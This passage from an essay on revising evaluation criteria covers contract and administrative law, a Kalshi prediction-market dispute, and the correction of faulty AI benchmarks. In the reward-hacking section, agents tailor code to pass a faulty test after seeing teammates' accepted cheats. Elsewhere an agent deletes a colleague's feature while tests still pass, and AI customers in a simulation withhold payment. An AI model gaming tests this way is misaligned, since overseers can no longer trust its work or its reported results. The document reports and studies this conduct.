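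If the agent and the worker can't agree, the old rule should apply to the whole batch, since the worker priced all 1,000 photos under it. A split is better for open-ended work, where each day's photos are priced separately and neither side has promised a total. The old rule should then apply to photos labeled before the worker reads the notice, and the new rule to photos labeled afterward. If the agent sends the notice at midnight and the worker labels 60 more photos before reading it, the old rule should apply to those 60.

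The agent could send this to everyone who has seen the posting:

> **Version 2, 9 March.** For jobs accepted from today, a photo counts as correct only if all five of its labels are correct. We pay $2,320 if at least 950 of the 1,000 photos are correct. If you accepted version 1, it still applies to your whole batch at the old price, unless you ask us before 16 March to switch the whole batch to version 2 at the new price.

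The last sentence reverses the rule in *Cornell*, where carrying on after notice counts as acceptance. That rule makes sense for a bank with a million accounts, but an agent with ten labellers can ask them whether they agree. Silence is also poor evidence of agreement. The American Law Institute accepts that most consumers can't reasonably be expected to learn their contract terms.

### How well agents absorb a change

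An AI agent may receive new criteria, agree to them and still fail to follow them. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 181 web tasks whose goals changed during the task. For example, a user might ask for a daytime flight, then add that it must be nonstop, or allow an overnight flight if daytime ones cost over $150 more. Each change arrived when the agent reached a set stage of the task, such as seeing the first search results, so that fast and slow agents received it at comparable points.

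The best model met every requirement in 43.1% of tasks and the worst in 28.2%. The changes are probably not the main reason for these low scores. On 30 tasks where the user only added requirements, the researchers also tested the agents with all the requirements given at the start. Compared with this, receiving them in stages improved 32% of the results, worsened 28% and left the rest unchanged. Agents adjusted sensibly right after a change about two-thirds of the time, but often broke the new requirement later. For example, one agent worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but still chose the more expensive one.

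The most useful result for an administrator concerns how to deliver a change. With one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of handling it:

| What happened at each change | Average share of requirements met | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carried on with the original messages | 0.647 | 50.3 |
| The system merged all the instructions into one updated goal | 0.718 | 44.9 |
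| The browser went back to the start | 0.586 | 59.7 |
| The browser went back to the start, with one updated goal | 0.525 | 61.5 |

An administrator should therefore probably send the complete new criteria rather than a string of amendments, and let the performer keep any work that is still valid. At least one developer has built a similar rule into its agents. In *Apodex 1.1* (Apodex Team, 2026), a message that clarifies the evidence or method is part of the same task, while a material change to the objective or deliverables starts a new task contract that can reuse the existing work. This is close to the distinction between clarification and revision, where a revision gets a new version number.

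Changes to a software project can do more damage. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent to a certain point, saved its state and resumed it from there twice, once with a change and once without. They did this at nine points in each of 120 scenarios. All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 67.35% to 24.79%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 62.01% to 18.33%. Late changes hurt both more than early ones, though the reverse was true for a few weaker systems.

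Those figures are weaker evidence about revised criteria than they might seem. The scenarios cover twelve kinds of change, including edits by colleagues, expired tool sessions and out-of-date test results, and only ten scenarios involve a revised goal. Each kind has equal weight in the overall rates, so revised goals account for only a twelfth of the result. Huang and colleagues describe two of the revised-goal scenarios in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol failed both, but it also failed them when the goal stayed the same. The runs with a change also had to pass extra checks, for example that the agent had looked at the current state of the project before editing. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that telling an agent about a change is enough. The researchers gave five systems a notice of the change and a fresh view of the project, and finally removed the earlier conversation. Together these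 steps raised the combined success rate by only 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%.

In one scenario, a colleague added a feature to the project while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing something else. The agent removed the feature, and all 39 original tests still passed. An administrator that changes its criteria should check that its acceptance test reflects the new criteria, or it may approve work that meets only the old ones.

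### What performers learn from past rulings

Performers also infer the criteria in practice from what the administrator has accepted before. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. In teams, agents could also read their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

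Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among team members who had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. All of them had the same written rule. In another experiment, 96% copied a cheat marked as accepted, but 68% did when a line was added about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Even after an honest teammate warned them, 82% cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

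If an administrator posts version 2 of its criteria while its public record contains many approvals under version 1, performers may follow the record instead of the new version. The administrator could label each past approval with the version it was based on and state in the new notice which earlier rulings no longer hold.

Nobody has tested whether that works. Vaid never changed the written rule, so the experiments don't show how agents respond when an administrator announces a new one. The audit line comes closest, but it withdrew only one ruling and left the rule as it was. The agents may also have been copying a method as much as following a precedent. No correct program could pass the faulty test, but a teammate's cheat showed them code that did, and most agents copied it even when it was recorded as "rejected". A worker wouldn't learn a trick like that from an approved batch of photo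 labels. Vaid's agents were also breaking a clear prohibition, whereas a worker breaks no rule by expecting the agent to approve a fifth batch label by label after seeing it approve four that way.

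## Changing criteria for work already done

Suppose the worker has delivered all 5,000 labels when the agent writes, "To clarify, a photo counts as accurate only if all five of its labels are right." Most disputes over finished work depend on whether such a message clarifies the criteria or changes them, whatever the agent calls it.

### Clarification or revision?

US government agencies face this problem when they amend a regulation and want the new text to cover past events. They can't make retroactive rules unless Congress has given them that power, but many federal appeals courts don't regard a clarification as retroactive at all. Judge Rendell (2008), in *Levy v. Sterling Holding Company, LLC*, set out four questions for telling a clarification from a change:

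1. Was the old text ambiguous?
2. Does the new text resolve the ambiguity, or at least try to?
3. Is that answer consistent with the old text?
4. Is it consistent with how the agency treated the issue before?

The case concerned a law that requires company insiders to hand over any profit from buying and selling the company's shares within six months. In August 1999 Fairchild Semiconductor converted the preferred shares of two large investors into common stock. Five months later, after the price had risen 84%, they sold 18 million common shares between them. A shareholder sued to recover the profit for Fairchild. The investors relied on an exemption for any "grant, award or other acquisition from the issuer". In 2002 the appeals court ruled that this covered only transactions connected with pay, so it did not apply to the conversion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had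 written the exemption, disagreed, and in 2005 it amended the text to cover transactions whether or not they were connected with pay.

Rendell's court held that the amendment was a clarification, so the investors kept their profit. The phrase "other acquisition" had been ambiguous, the new text settled its meaning, and the old text had never mentioned pay. When the SEC adopted the old rule in 1996, it also wrote that a transaction did not need a compensatory element. That was three years before Fairchild converted the shares, so the SEC can't have invented the position for the lawsuit.

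The court gave little weight to the SEC's description of the amendment as a clarification, although some other appeals courts do consider the label. The decision relied partly on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The four questions are still useful to an administrator because answering them requires evidence rather than deference.

| Question | The SEC's amendment | "Count whole photos" in the photo job |
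|---|---|---|
| Was the old text ambiguous? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the new text resolve it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it consistent with the old text? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it consistent with past practice? | Yes, a published statement from 1996 | There is no past practice |

The three answers in favour of the agent's message would also favour the opposite message, "We count each label separately", because the wording supports both readings and either one resolves the ambiguity. Comparing the texts can expose a false clarification, such as "we meant 97% of labels", but only past practice can distinguish between the two honest readings.

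The agent therefore needs a record that predates the dispute and that the worker could have seen. If it had published the scores of three earlier jobs with the same wording, all counted using the photo, its message would be a clarification. A private note from the principal would show that the principal was sincere, but the worker could not have followed it.

If there is no record, the agent should treat the message as a revision and interpret the original posting as if it had never sent the message. It has more reason for caution than the SEC had, because its principal saves $2,000, whereas the SEC stood to gain no money from its reading. Rendell also noted that courts apply different rules when an amendment to the criminal sentencing guidelines would lengthen someone's sentence. Losing a fee is far less serious than a longer sentence, but the worker, like the defendant, can't go back and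 act differently.

### The argument against retroactive revision

The case against applying a revised criterion to finished work has three premises:

1. A criterion can guide people only if they can know it when they act.
2. The administrator invited the performer to act on the criterion, and the performer can't take back the time or money spent.
3. Someone who revises a criterion after seeing the results knows which wording would benefit them.

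If all three hold, the revision can't improve the work. It benefits the person who makes it and moves a loss onto the person who had the least control over the wording. An administrator would need a strong reason to do that.

The premise about knowledge comes from Lon Fuller, who also co-wrote the article on reliance damages. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is making retroactive rules. Fuller thought of law as a way of governing conduct by rules, and nobody can obey a rule that doesn't exist yet.

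One objection is that any ruling on an ambiguous criterion is also retroactive, because the worker could not know how a reviewer would decide. Fuller accepted that courts rule retroactively whenever they settle the meaning of an unclear rule. But a reviewer has to justify the decision from the posting and other material that existed while the worker was labelling, so a careful worker could have predicted it or at least seen the risk. Even a careful worker could not have known what the principal would want later. The premise therefore allows administrators to decide unclear cases, but not on the basis of their current wishes.

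The importance of an invitation to rely depends on what the performer did. The US Supreme Court set out a useful test in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A co-worker had sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf, and she sought damages under a statute that Congress passed while her appeal was pending. Under the Court's test, if applying a new law would take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions, courts presume that the law does not apply to past events unless Congress clearly provided for it. Landgraf lost because the employer would have had to pay more for past events than the law allowed at the time, even though the harassment was already unlawful when it happened.

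The Court also accepted that a law isn't retroactive just because it upsets someone's plans. Suppose the worker bought a second monitor, hoping for many more jobs under the per-label rule. A stricter rule for future jobs would disappoint the worker but take away nothing they had earned. But if the posting, properly read, entitled the worker to $2,000, refusing to pay for the finished labels would take away money they had already earned.

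A principal can save money by choosing how to read unclear terms after it has inspected the work. Suppose a posting has two such terms. The worker is sure to pass under the ordinary reading of each and has an 80% chance of passing under the harsher one, independently for the two terms. If the principal can choose its readings afterward, it has to pay only when the work passes both harsher readings, which happens 64% of the time. A $2,000 job is then worth $1,280 to the worker on average, and the worker would have to charge $3,125 to average $2,000. Even an honest principal may be drawn to the reading that saves it money. AI principals may be too, since some of the customers in ContractSim withheld their last payment once the food had arrived.

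The principal loses too if it has to pay for labels it can't use, but its agent chose the wording and could have tested it by asking one question.

### Unfair surprise and legitimate expectations

Two lines of cases deal with rule-makers that let people act on one understanding and later adopted another.

For decades, American drug companies treated the representatives who visit doctors as "outside salesmen", who have no right to overtime pay. The Department of Labor never objected. In 2009 it began to argue in court briefs that the companies did owe overtime. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the department's new reading of its own regulations. The Court reasoned that deferring would cause "unfair surprise", because companies would face enormous bills for conduct that long preceded the new reading.

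After that finding, the justices still had to read the law for themselves, and the company won by five votes to four. The department lost its special authority over the meaning of its rules because of the surprise, but this did not guarantee the companies their preferred reading. An agent that announces its reading of the criteria only when it judges the work should lose its authority over their meaning in the same way, so that a neutral reviewer gives its reading no more weight than the worker's. The case for this is stronger the longer the agent has watched people work on another understanding without objecting.

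English courts sometimes go further and hold a public body to its promise. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled after a road accident, moved to Mardon House, a care home, in 1993. The health authority had promised her and a few other patients that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close the home. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that she had a legitimate expectation of staying and that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power.

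The judges distinguished three kinds of case. Sometimes a public body need only consider its earlier policy before changing it, and sometimes it must consult people first. But when it has promised a specific benefit, a court may itself weigh the unfairness of breaking the promise against the reasons for breaking it. Coughlan's case was strong because the promise mattered greatly to her, the authority had made it to only a few people, and keeping it would mainly cost money.

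The photo job resembles her case in two of these respects, since the agent promised a specific payment to one worker and only money is at stake. A remark on the principal's website that it "usually counts labels" would be closer to a general policy, which the principal could change after telling people. The doctrine binds only public bodies, so a labeller working for a private client would normally have to sue in contract. An administrator can still use the doctrine to think about how firm a commitment it has made, and to how many people.

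### When reaching back may be justified

The argument supports a strong presumption against retroactive revision, but it doesn't rule it out. The Court in *Landgraf* mentioned several legitimate reasons for retroactive laws, including correcting mistakes, responding to emergencies and stopping people from getting around a new law before it takes effect.

Fuller gave an example of a mistake that needs a retroactive fix. A statute makes marriages invalid unless the certificate carries an official stamp, but the printing press breaks down and nobody can get one. A later statute validating the marriages is retroactive, but it gives the couples what they had reason to expect. An agent can correct a plain error in a similar way. If it accidentally offers "$2,000 per photo", it can insist on paying $2,000 for the job. If the worker could not have noticed the error, such as a wrong code for "bicycle"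 in the labelling guide, the agent should correct the guide for later jobs and count this worker's bicycle labels as right.

An agent rarely needs a new rule to deal with fraud. Suppose a worker discovers that the reviewer checks only the first 100 of 1,000 photos, so the worker labels those carefully and the rest at random. The criterion always covered all the photos, so the agent can check the remaining 900 without changing it.

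Loopholes are harder to judge. Suppose the worker used an AI model to label all the photos in an hour, and 97% of the labels are right. A principal that expected 60 hours of human work may feel cheated, but it asked for accurate labels and got them. If it wants people to do the work, it can require that in the next version. An administrator should call work abusive only if the performer could tell that it would defeat the job's evident purpose, not because the performer achieved that purpose with less effort.

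Serious harm can justify stopping immediately. If the labels turn out to reveal where the people in the photos live, the agent should not let anyone use them, whatever the criteria were. The danger justifies locking away the files, but it doesn't justify withholding the worker's pay unless the worker caused the harm or knew about it.

Regulators often make the same separation. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker* records that in July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, suspended an emergency rule made by the exchange Kalshi and directed it to fulfil open trades involving people in Michigan. In November a federal judge barred Kalshi from offering sports contracts on the lands of four tribes in New Mexico but did not unwind the contracts people already held. Existing deals don't always survive, though. The brokerage Robinhood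 agreed to stop offering new sports contracts in Michigan by 9 September and to close its customers' remaining positions there by 9 October, which gave those customers a month.

Before making a change that seems only to help the performer, such as paying a labeller who reached 94%, the agent should check whether it harms anyone else. The SEC's amendment let two investors keep profit that would otherwise have gone to Fairchild. If ten labellers are competing for one bonus, lowering the mark for one of them reduces the other nine's chances of winning it. In a prediction market, nearly every change that helps one side hurts the other.

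Consent can also justify a change, if it is informed and freely given. The worker needs to know how the labels score under both readings and that the original terms still apply if they refuse. "Take $1,000 today or argue for months" is a poor test of consent when the agent holds both the labels and the money. One person's agreement doesn't bind anyone else, such as a friend who checked half the photos for a share of the payment.

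### The bet on Khamenei leaving office

In January 2026 Kalshi opened a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's Supreme Leader, with separate contracts for several deadlines. People at Kalshi made the decisions that followed, so the case is evidence of how an administrator can get into trouble but not of how an AI agent would behave.

Traders saw a short summary of the rules, which stated for the earliest deadline that the market would resolve to "Yes" if Khamenei "leaves office before March 1, 2026". Under a separate provision, if a leader left solely because he had died, Kalshi would calculate the payment to each side from the last traded price before the death. Two traders, Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman, quote both texts in a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) and allege that Kalshi never adequately disclosed the exception.

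On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and news outlets began to report that the strikes had killed Khamenei. Kalshi kept accepting trades until about 2:59 p.m. Eastern time. During the day, its official account announced that the odds of Khamenei being out had "surged to 68%", and its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, reposted it. At about 10:06 p.m. Kalshi closed the market and announced that it would settle at the last price before the death.

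According to the traders, Kalshi put a prominent green box about the exception on the trading page only after the attack had begun. It also had to correct its first notice. MEXC reports that a co-founder acknowledged earlier disclosures had been grammatically ambiguous.

Less than an hour after closing the market, Kalshi emailed the affected traders and promised to refund all fees. People who had bought before the death would receive the last fair price before it, and people who had paid more than that afterwards would get their cost back. The email described the settlement as "clear in our rules" but conceded that many users had not fully understood those rules. The reimbursements came to about $2.2 million. Mansour promised to display such exceptions more prominently, and CoinGape's *Prediction Market Kalshi Faces Class Action Over Iran War-Linked Bets* reports that Kalshi would also revise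 its rules for markets involving death.

The remedies would have left Risch with very different amounts. He bought 329 contracts for the March deadline at 10 cents on 18 February and another 781 at 6 cents on the day of the attack, spending $84.93 including fees. A "Yes" would have paid him $1 a contract, or $1,110. The traders say that Kalshi never adequately explained how it chose the settlement price. If that price was 7 cents, about where the contract traded that day, he would have received $82.87, including $5.17 in refunded fees. That is nearly what he spent but less than a tenth of what he expected to win.

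Press reports differ on the size of the dispute. Chepkova (2026), in *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*, calls it a $50 million market, while Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets after ‘death carveout’* describes a $54 million lawsuit. In the complaint, $54 million is the total trading volume across all the deadlines, which counts a contract again each time someone resells it. It is not the amount at stake on the March deadline or the damages claimed. The $50 million is probably a rounded or slightly earlier figure for the same volume.

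Risch and Gliksman sued on 5 March in a federal court in California, on behalf of everyone in the United States who held "Yes" when trading stopped. In late November, DeFi Rate's tracker still listed the case as pending, now in the Southern District of New York, with no ruling recorded, but DeFi Rate had last checked the docket in August.

Kalshi says that no rule changed. According to the company, it does not list markets on death, this policy was in the market's rules, and it made no money from the market and covered losses itself. Such an exception also has a serious purpose, because a contract that pays when a leader dies gives people a reason to want him killed. The traders reply that there was no hint of the exception in the summary, even though death was the most foreseeable way for an 85-year-old ruler to leave office while an American fleet waited nearby. They also suspect that the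 exception may not have been on the trading page when Risch first bought.

The questions from the SEC case don't settle this dispute, because neither text is ambiguous. A leader who dies has left office in the ordinary sense of the words, and the exception plainly covers death. The two texts therefore lead to different outcomes in the most likely case. If users could find the exception from the start, Kalshi revised nothing, and a specific term normally outweighs a general one. Even so, the rulings on the burglary policy and the Air Canada chatbot suggest that customers shouldn't have to search elsewhere for a term that cancels what they have just read. If Kalshi added the exception after 18 February, applying it to the contracts Risch bought that day was a retroactive revision. Kalshi's records of what appeared on the page, and when, would show which happened.

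The buyers' positions also differ. Gliksman made his last purchase at 2:51 p.m., eight minutes before trading stopped, for about 6 cents a contract. By the traders' own account, reports of the death were already circulating widely. If those reports were true and death counted, each contract was worth a dollar, so the low price suggests that many traders either doubted the news or knew about the exception. It also gave a careful buyer a reason to read the full rules. Risch had no such warning ten days earlier. The complaint itself groups people who bought before 28 February separately from those who bought that day.

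Resolving the market to "Yes" would have harmed traders on the other side who had read the exception and relied on it. Kalshi could have avoided that by paying the difference itself, though we can't tell from the trading volume how much this would have cost. Adding one more sentence to the January summary would have taken almost no effort: "If he dies in office, we pay the last price before his death."

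### Choosing a remedy

An administrator that has made its criteria unclear can honour the interpretation people relied on, pay their costs, split the loss, or cancel the deal and refund everyone. The table compares these options for the photo job, using the worker's valuation of $1,200 for all 60 hours. The last column assumes that the worker turned down another 60-hour job that paid $1,500.

| Remedy | Principal pays | Worker's gain or loss | Compared with taking the other job |
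|---|---|---|---|
| Honour the per-label reading and repair 120 photos | $2,240 | +$800 | +$500 |
| Honour the per-label reading, no repair | $2,000 | +$800 | +$500 |
| Pay the worker's costs | $1,200 | $0 | −$300 |
| Split the $2,000 price | $1,000 | −$200 | −$500 |
| Cancel, return the labels and refund | $0 | −$1,200 | −$1,500 |

If somebody can correct each of the 120 faulty photos for $2, the principal gets 1,000 fully correct photos for $240 more than the agreed price, and the worker is no worse off than if the posting had been clear. The two sides are fighting over $2,000, but the defect costs only $240 to fix. Rejecting the work would leave the worker with a $1,200 loss to spare the principal that repair.

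Honouring the old reading is the natural remedy when the criterion was clear or the better interpretation favours the performer. It is harder to justify if repair is very expensive, or if the performer had as much reason as the administrator to notice the problem. In that case the two sides could split the repair cost equally without changing the price. The worker would receive $1,880 and the principal would pay $2,120 in total, including the repair. Splitting the $2,000 instead is less even-handed than it sounds, because it leaves the worker $200 behind while the principal gets labels worth $1,500 for $1,000.

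Reimbursing the performer's costs is appropriate when the better reading of the criteria favours the administrator but the administrator's careless wording misled the performer. Even then, the principal shouldn't profit from the confusion. If it pays $1,200 in costs and keeps labels that would have cost $1,500 elsewhere, it is $300 ahead. It should pay the full $1,500 or give up the labels, though giving them up is hard to verify because anyone can keep a copy of a file.

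Refunds work well when people have lost little besides money. The worker in the photo job paid nothing to take part, so a refund would not compensate them for their 60 hours of work. Even full payment for those hours would be $300 less than they would have earned from the job they turned down. If they have a dated message declining that job, the agent can add the $300.

Traders also lose the chance to place other bets, though this loss is harder to prove. Risch paid $34.98, including fees, for his 329 contracts on 18 February. If another exchange had offered the same bet at the same price without an exception for death, his contracts there would have paid $329, so a refund would leave him about $294 worse off. But an exchange can't take traders' word for what they would otherwise have bought, because after the event everybody would name the winning bet. For people who bought before the wording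 came into doubt, it can instead pay out according to the summary it showed them and cover the difference itself. If this could cost too much, the exchange should cap such payments before trading opens, so that buyers can take the cap into account when deciding what price to pay.

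## Correcting a test after its scores have been published

A faulty test score can mislead people, whereas an exchange that honours a faulty summary only loses money. The score is a claim about what a person or an AI system can do, and many people who rely on it never took the test. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies use coding scores to decide which tools to buy. OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

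If an administrator knows that a test marks correct work as wrong but leaves the published scores alone, those scores keep misinforming the people who rely on them. Changing the test without telling them also misleads them, because the old and new scores aren't comparable. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version of a test of office tasks and 57% on the corrected version. Anyone who compared a 2024 score on the old version with a 2026 score on the corrected one could mistake that eight-point difference for progress.

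Correcting a score is a separate decision from changing any reward promised for it. Suppose a company pays $10,000 to the developer of the top-scoring system, then finds a grading fault that had kept another system out of first place. The company should correct the ranking, because readers want to know which system is better. It can still let the first developer keep the money, for the same reasons that other finished work is protected, and it may owe the second developer a prize as well.

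### How removing faulty items can change the order

Suppose a coding test has 100 tasks, and an audit finds that the hidden tests for 20 of them reject some correct solutions. All 20 are long tasks. The agent that runs the coding test has kept every solution, so it can either drop the 20 tasks or repair their hidden tests and regrade the solutions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the 80 sound tasks | 56 | 58 |
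| Passes on the 20 faulty tasks, as first graded | 8 | 2 |
| Published score | 64% | 60% |
| Score with the faulty tasks dropped | 70% | 72.5% |
| Passes on the 20 tasks after repair | 15 | 10 |
| Score with all 100 tasks after repair | 71% | 68% |

Dropping the 20 faulty tasks puts B ahead, but repairing them puts A back in the lead. A is better at long tasks, and dropping the faulty ones removes most of the evidence of that. The 80 remaining tasks are all sound, but together they measure something slightly different from what the full test was meant to.

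These leads are also small. If the tasks are a random sample of the work readers care about, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points. The agent should publish all three pairs of scores and tell readers that the test can't show which system is better.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | When it fits best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score everyone | The agent kept the submissions, and only the answer key or the grading was wrong | The new grading may have faults of its own |
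| Publish a new version beside the old | The instructions or materials have to change, or people tuned their work to the fault | Readers may compare scores across versions |
| Drop the bad items | A few items have no defensible answer | The remaining items may measure something else |
| Retire the test | Faults are widespread, or the systems have already seen the answers | The replacement may be no better |

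*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine tests of whether AI systems can apply written rules to individual cases. It allows re-scoring if the rules, the question and the facts of the case stay the same. One tax test met this condition. Its answer key ignored an instruction to enter zero when a subtotal was negative, and restoring that step changed 27 of 300 answers. The gap between the models Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 narrowed from 14 accepted answers to 4.

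In another tax test, the grading program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every answer of zero, even when zero was right. Fixing both faults raised each of the three models' scores from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 and moved GPT6 Luna from first place to last, although the models' answers had not changed.

Re-scoring old answers doesn't work if the fault was in what the test takers saw. Xiao and Cai showed this with an amended bankruptcy task that gave models some intermediate amounts as already solved steps. Haiku 5.5 got 50 of 69 answers right with the benchmark's original amounts and 68 with revised ones. Re-scoring its first answers could not have recovered the difference, because the wrong amounts had probably affected those answers.

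The same problem arises when people have tuned their work to a faulty criterion. If a test has always required two spaces at the start of a line, developers may have built systems that add two. Re-scoring those systems under a one-space rule would penalise them for doing what the test rewarded, so the developers should be allowed to resubmit. An agent can look for signs of such tuning in the saved answers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) did this with a public test of identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence. A model that had memorised the faulty key should have lost points when the researchers corrected it. Of the 211 items whose answer changed, GPT-5.5 gained points on 190 and lost points on only 5.

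An agent also needs to check the re-grading itself. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined what happened when newer grading code scored old attempts at tau2-bench, a customer-service test. One correction, which the maintainers had announced, moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the program misidentified how four files had been recorded, and it rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. Those four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program printed them without reporting a problem. Liu recommends publishing the changes task by task and naming the grader's version beside every score. A task-by-task list would make drops this large easy to notice.

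If the agent publishes a new version, it should tell readers which scores they can compare. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of how well models know Australian clinical policy, does this in its release history. A score is comparable only with scores from the same version or from later versions that just added models. When the answer key for one item did not match the current guideline, the maintainers corrected it and re-scored the stored replies under a new version number. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) requires a new release whenever a label is revised, and earlier results stay tied to the old release.

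Adding a note beside a wrong score is a weaker remedy than correcting it. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Liu found that the grader had scored only about half of one agent's attempts at an airline test and counted the rest as failures. Scoring those attempts closed a 13-point gap between that agent and a rival. The maintainers confirmed the fault and added a notice within five weeks, but they did not correct the scores. People who had already copied the scores into a paper or a purchasing report would not see the notice. Liu suggests including a list of known errors in the downloadable data, so that anyone who downloads the results also gets the list.

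An agent that drops items should report how many it started with and how many remain. Xiao and Cai found a test whose grader skipped every question that a model gave no valid answer to. Gemma 4 scored 58.0% on the 232 questions that counted, close to Haiku 5.5's 58.6% on all 285. When the researchers counted Gemma's missing answers as wrong, its score fell to 47.2%. Ganhotra proposes publishing a second score on any cleaner subset, so readers can see how much the result depends on the doubtful items.

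### What corrected tests did to rankings

Zhu says in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on testing AI agents, that better unit tests changed 24% of the ranks in a leaderboard's top 50. The figure comes from *UTBoost*, in which Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) re-tested code that agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified by December 2024. They excluded agents that had not provided their code, which left 45.

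GPT-4o wrote extra tests for tasks that at least one agent had solved. Two of the researchers checked whether the old tests had been too weak whenever an agent's code had passed them but behaved differently from the original human fix on the new ones. The team also repaired the program that reads test results from the logs. Together these changes exposed 169 wrong passes, and 11 of the 45 agents (24.4%) changed rank. The top two agents, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, were now tied at 53.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks, 18 of 44 agents changed rank, though none moved more than three places.

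The extra unit tests account for only part of the 24%. They exposed 92 of the wrong passes, and the repaired log reader exposed 79, with a small overlap. Yu and colleagues re-tested only code that had passed, so scores could only fall. Correct code that the old tests had rejected stayed rejected, and fixing those cases too might have produced a different order.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrected errors in both directions. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a command line, and released the result as version 2.1. Some repairs changed the instructions or the computing resources, so they ran 19 agents on both versions instead of re-scoring old work. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking. The order barely changed, with a rank correlation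 of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since an agent rarely gets the same score twice.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image-recognition test. Accepting corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points, but the old and new rankings agreed closely (Kendall's tau was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings).

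A reader who only wants to know roughly which systems are strong can therefore tolerate a fair number of faulty items. Someone choosing between the top two needs more accurate scores, as does a safety team that takes extra precautions once a model scores above 70%. A score ten points too low could lead that team to release a model without those precautions.

### The two SWE-bench withdrawals

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because some tests were faulty and partly because models had evidently seen some of the tasks and fixes in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Correcting the hidden tests would not have solved this second problem, so retiring the benchmark was a reasonable choice.

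In February OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro instead. It had found fewer signs of memorised answers on that test, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too, after an audit in which it judged about 30% of the tasks broken. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not name a replacement. Developers who had followed the advice now had up to five months of scores on a test that OpenAI no longer recommended.

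The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents in mid-June, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Readers who saw only the index could have mistaken the change of test for an improvement in Codex. The *TestJack* audit found faults in DeepSWE too.

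An agent should therefore audit a replacement before recommending it, and give the index a new version number when it switches. Repair may also be a better option for Pro than it was for Verified. Dan and colleagues have already repaired many of Pro's tasks, and a maintainer can stop agents from copying old solutions by removing the project history.

### When graders change their criteria as they read

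Some criteria change during grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool to judge a language model's output. The tool suggested criteria and turned them into automatic checks. The model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets.

Five of the nine people in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that most of the entities being proper nouns was enough. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they can't work out what those criteria are without seeing outputs. A study of nine people on one task can't show how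 common criteria drift is, but it shows that it can happen to careful graders.

Suppose an agent grades 100 reports and relaxes a rule after the fortieth. If one report in ten breaks the old rule but satisfies the new one, four of the first 40 fail for something that is accepted in six of the last 60, so their grades depend on the order of grading. Keeping the old rule would make the grades consistent, but the agent would be applying a standard it now thinks is wrong. One study participant did this, giving an output a bad grade only to match earlier ones.

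The agent should instead regrade the early reports under the final wording, preferably without seeing their first grades. It can avoid much of this work by first settling the criteria on a trial batch that doesn't count. If reading the reports suggests a requirement the test takers couldn't have known about, the agent should save that requirement for the next version of the test.

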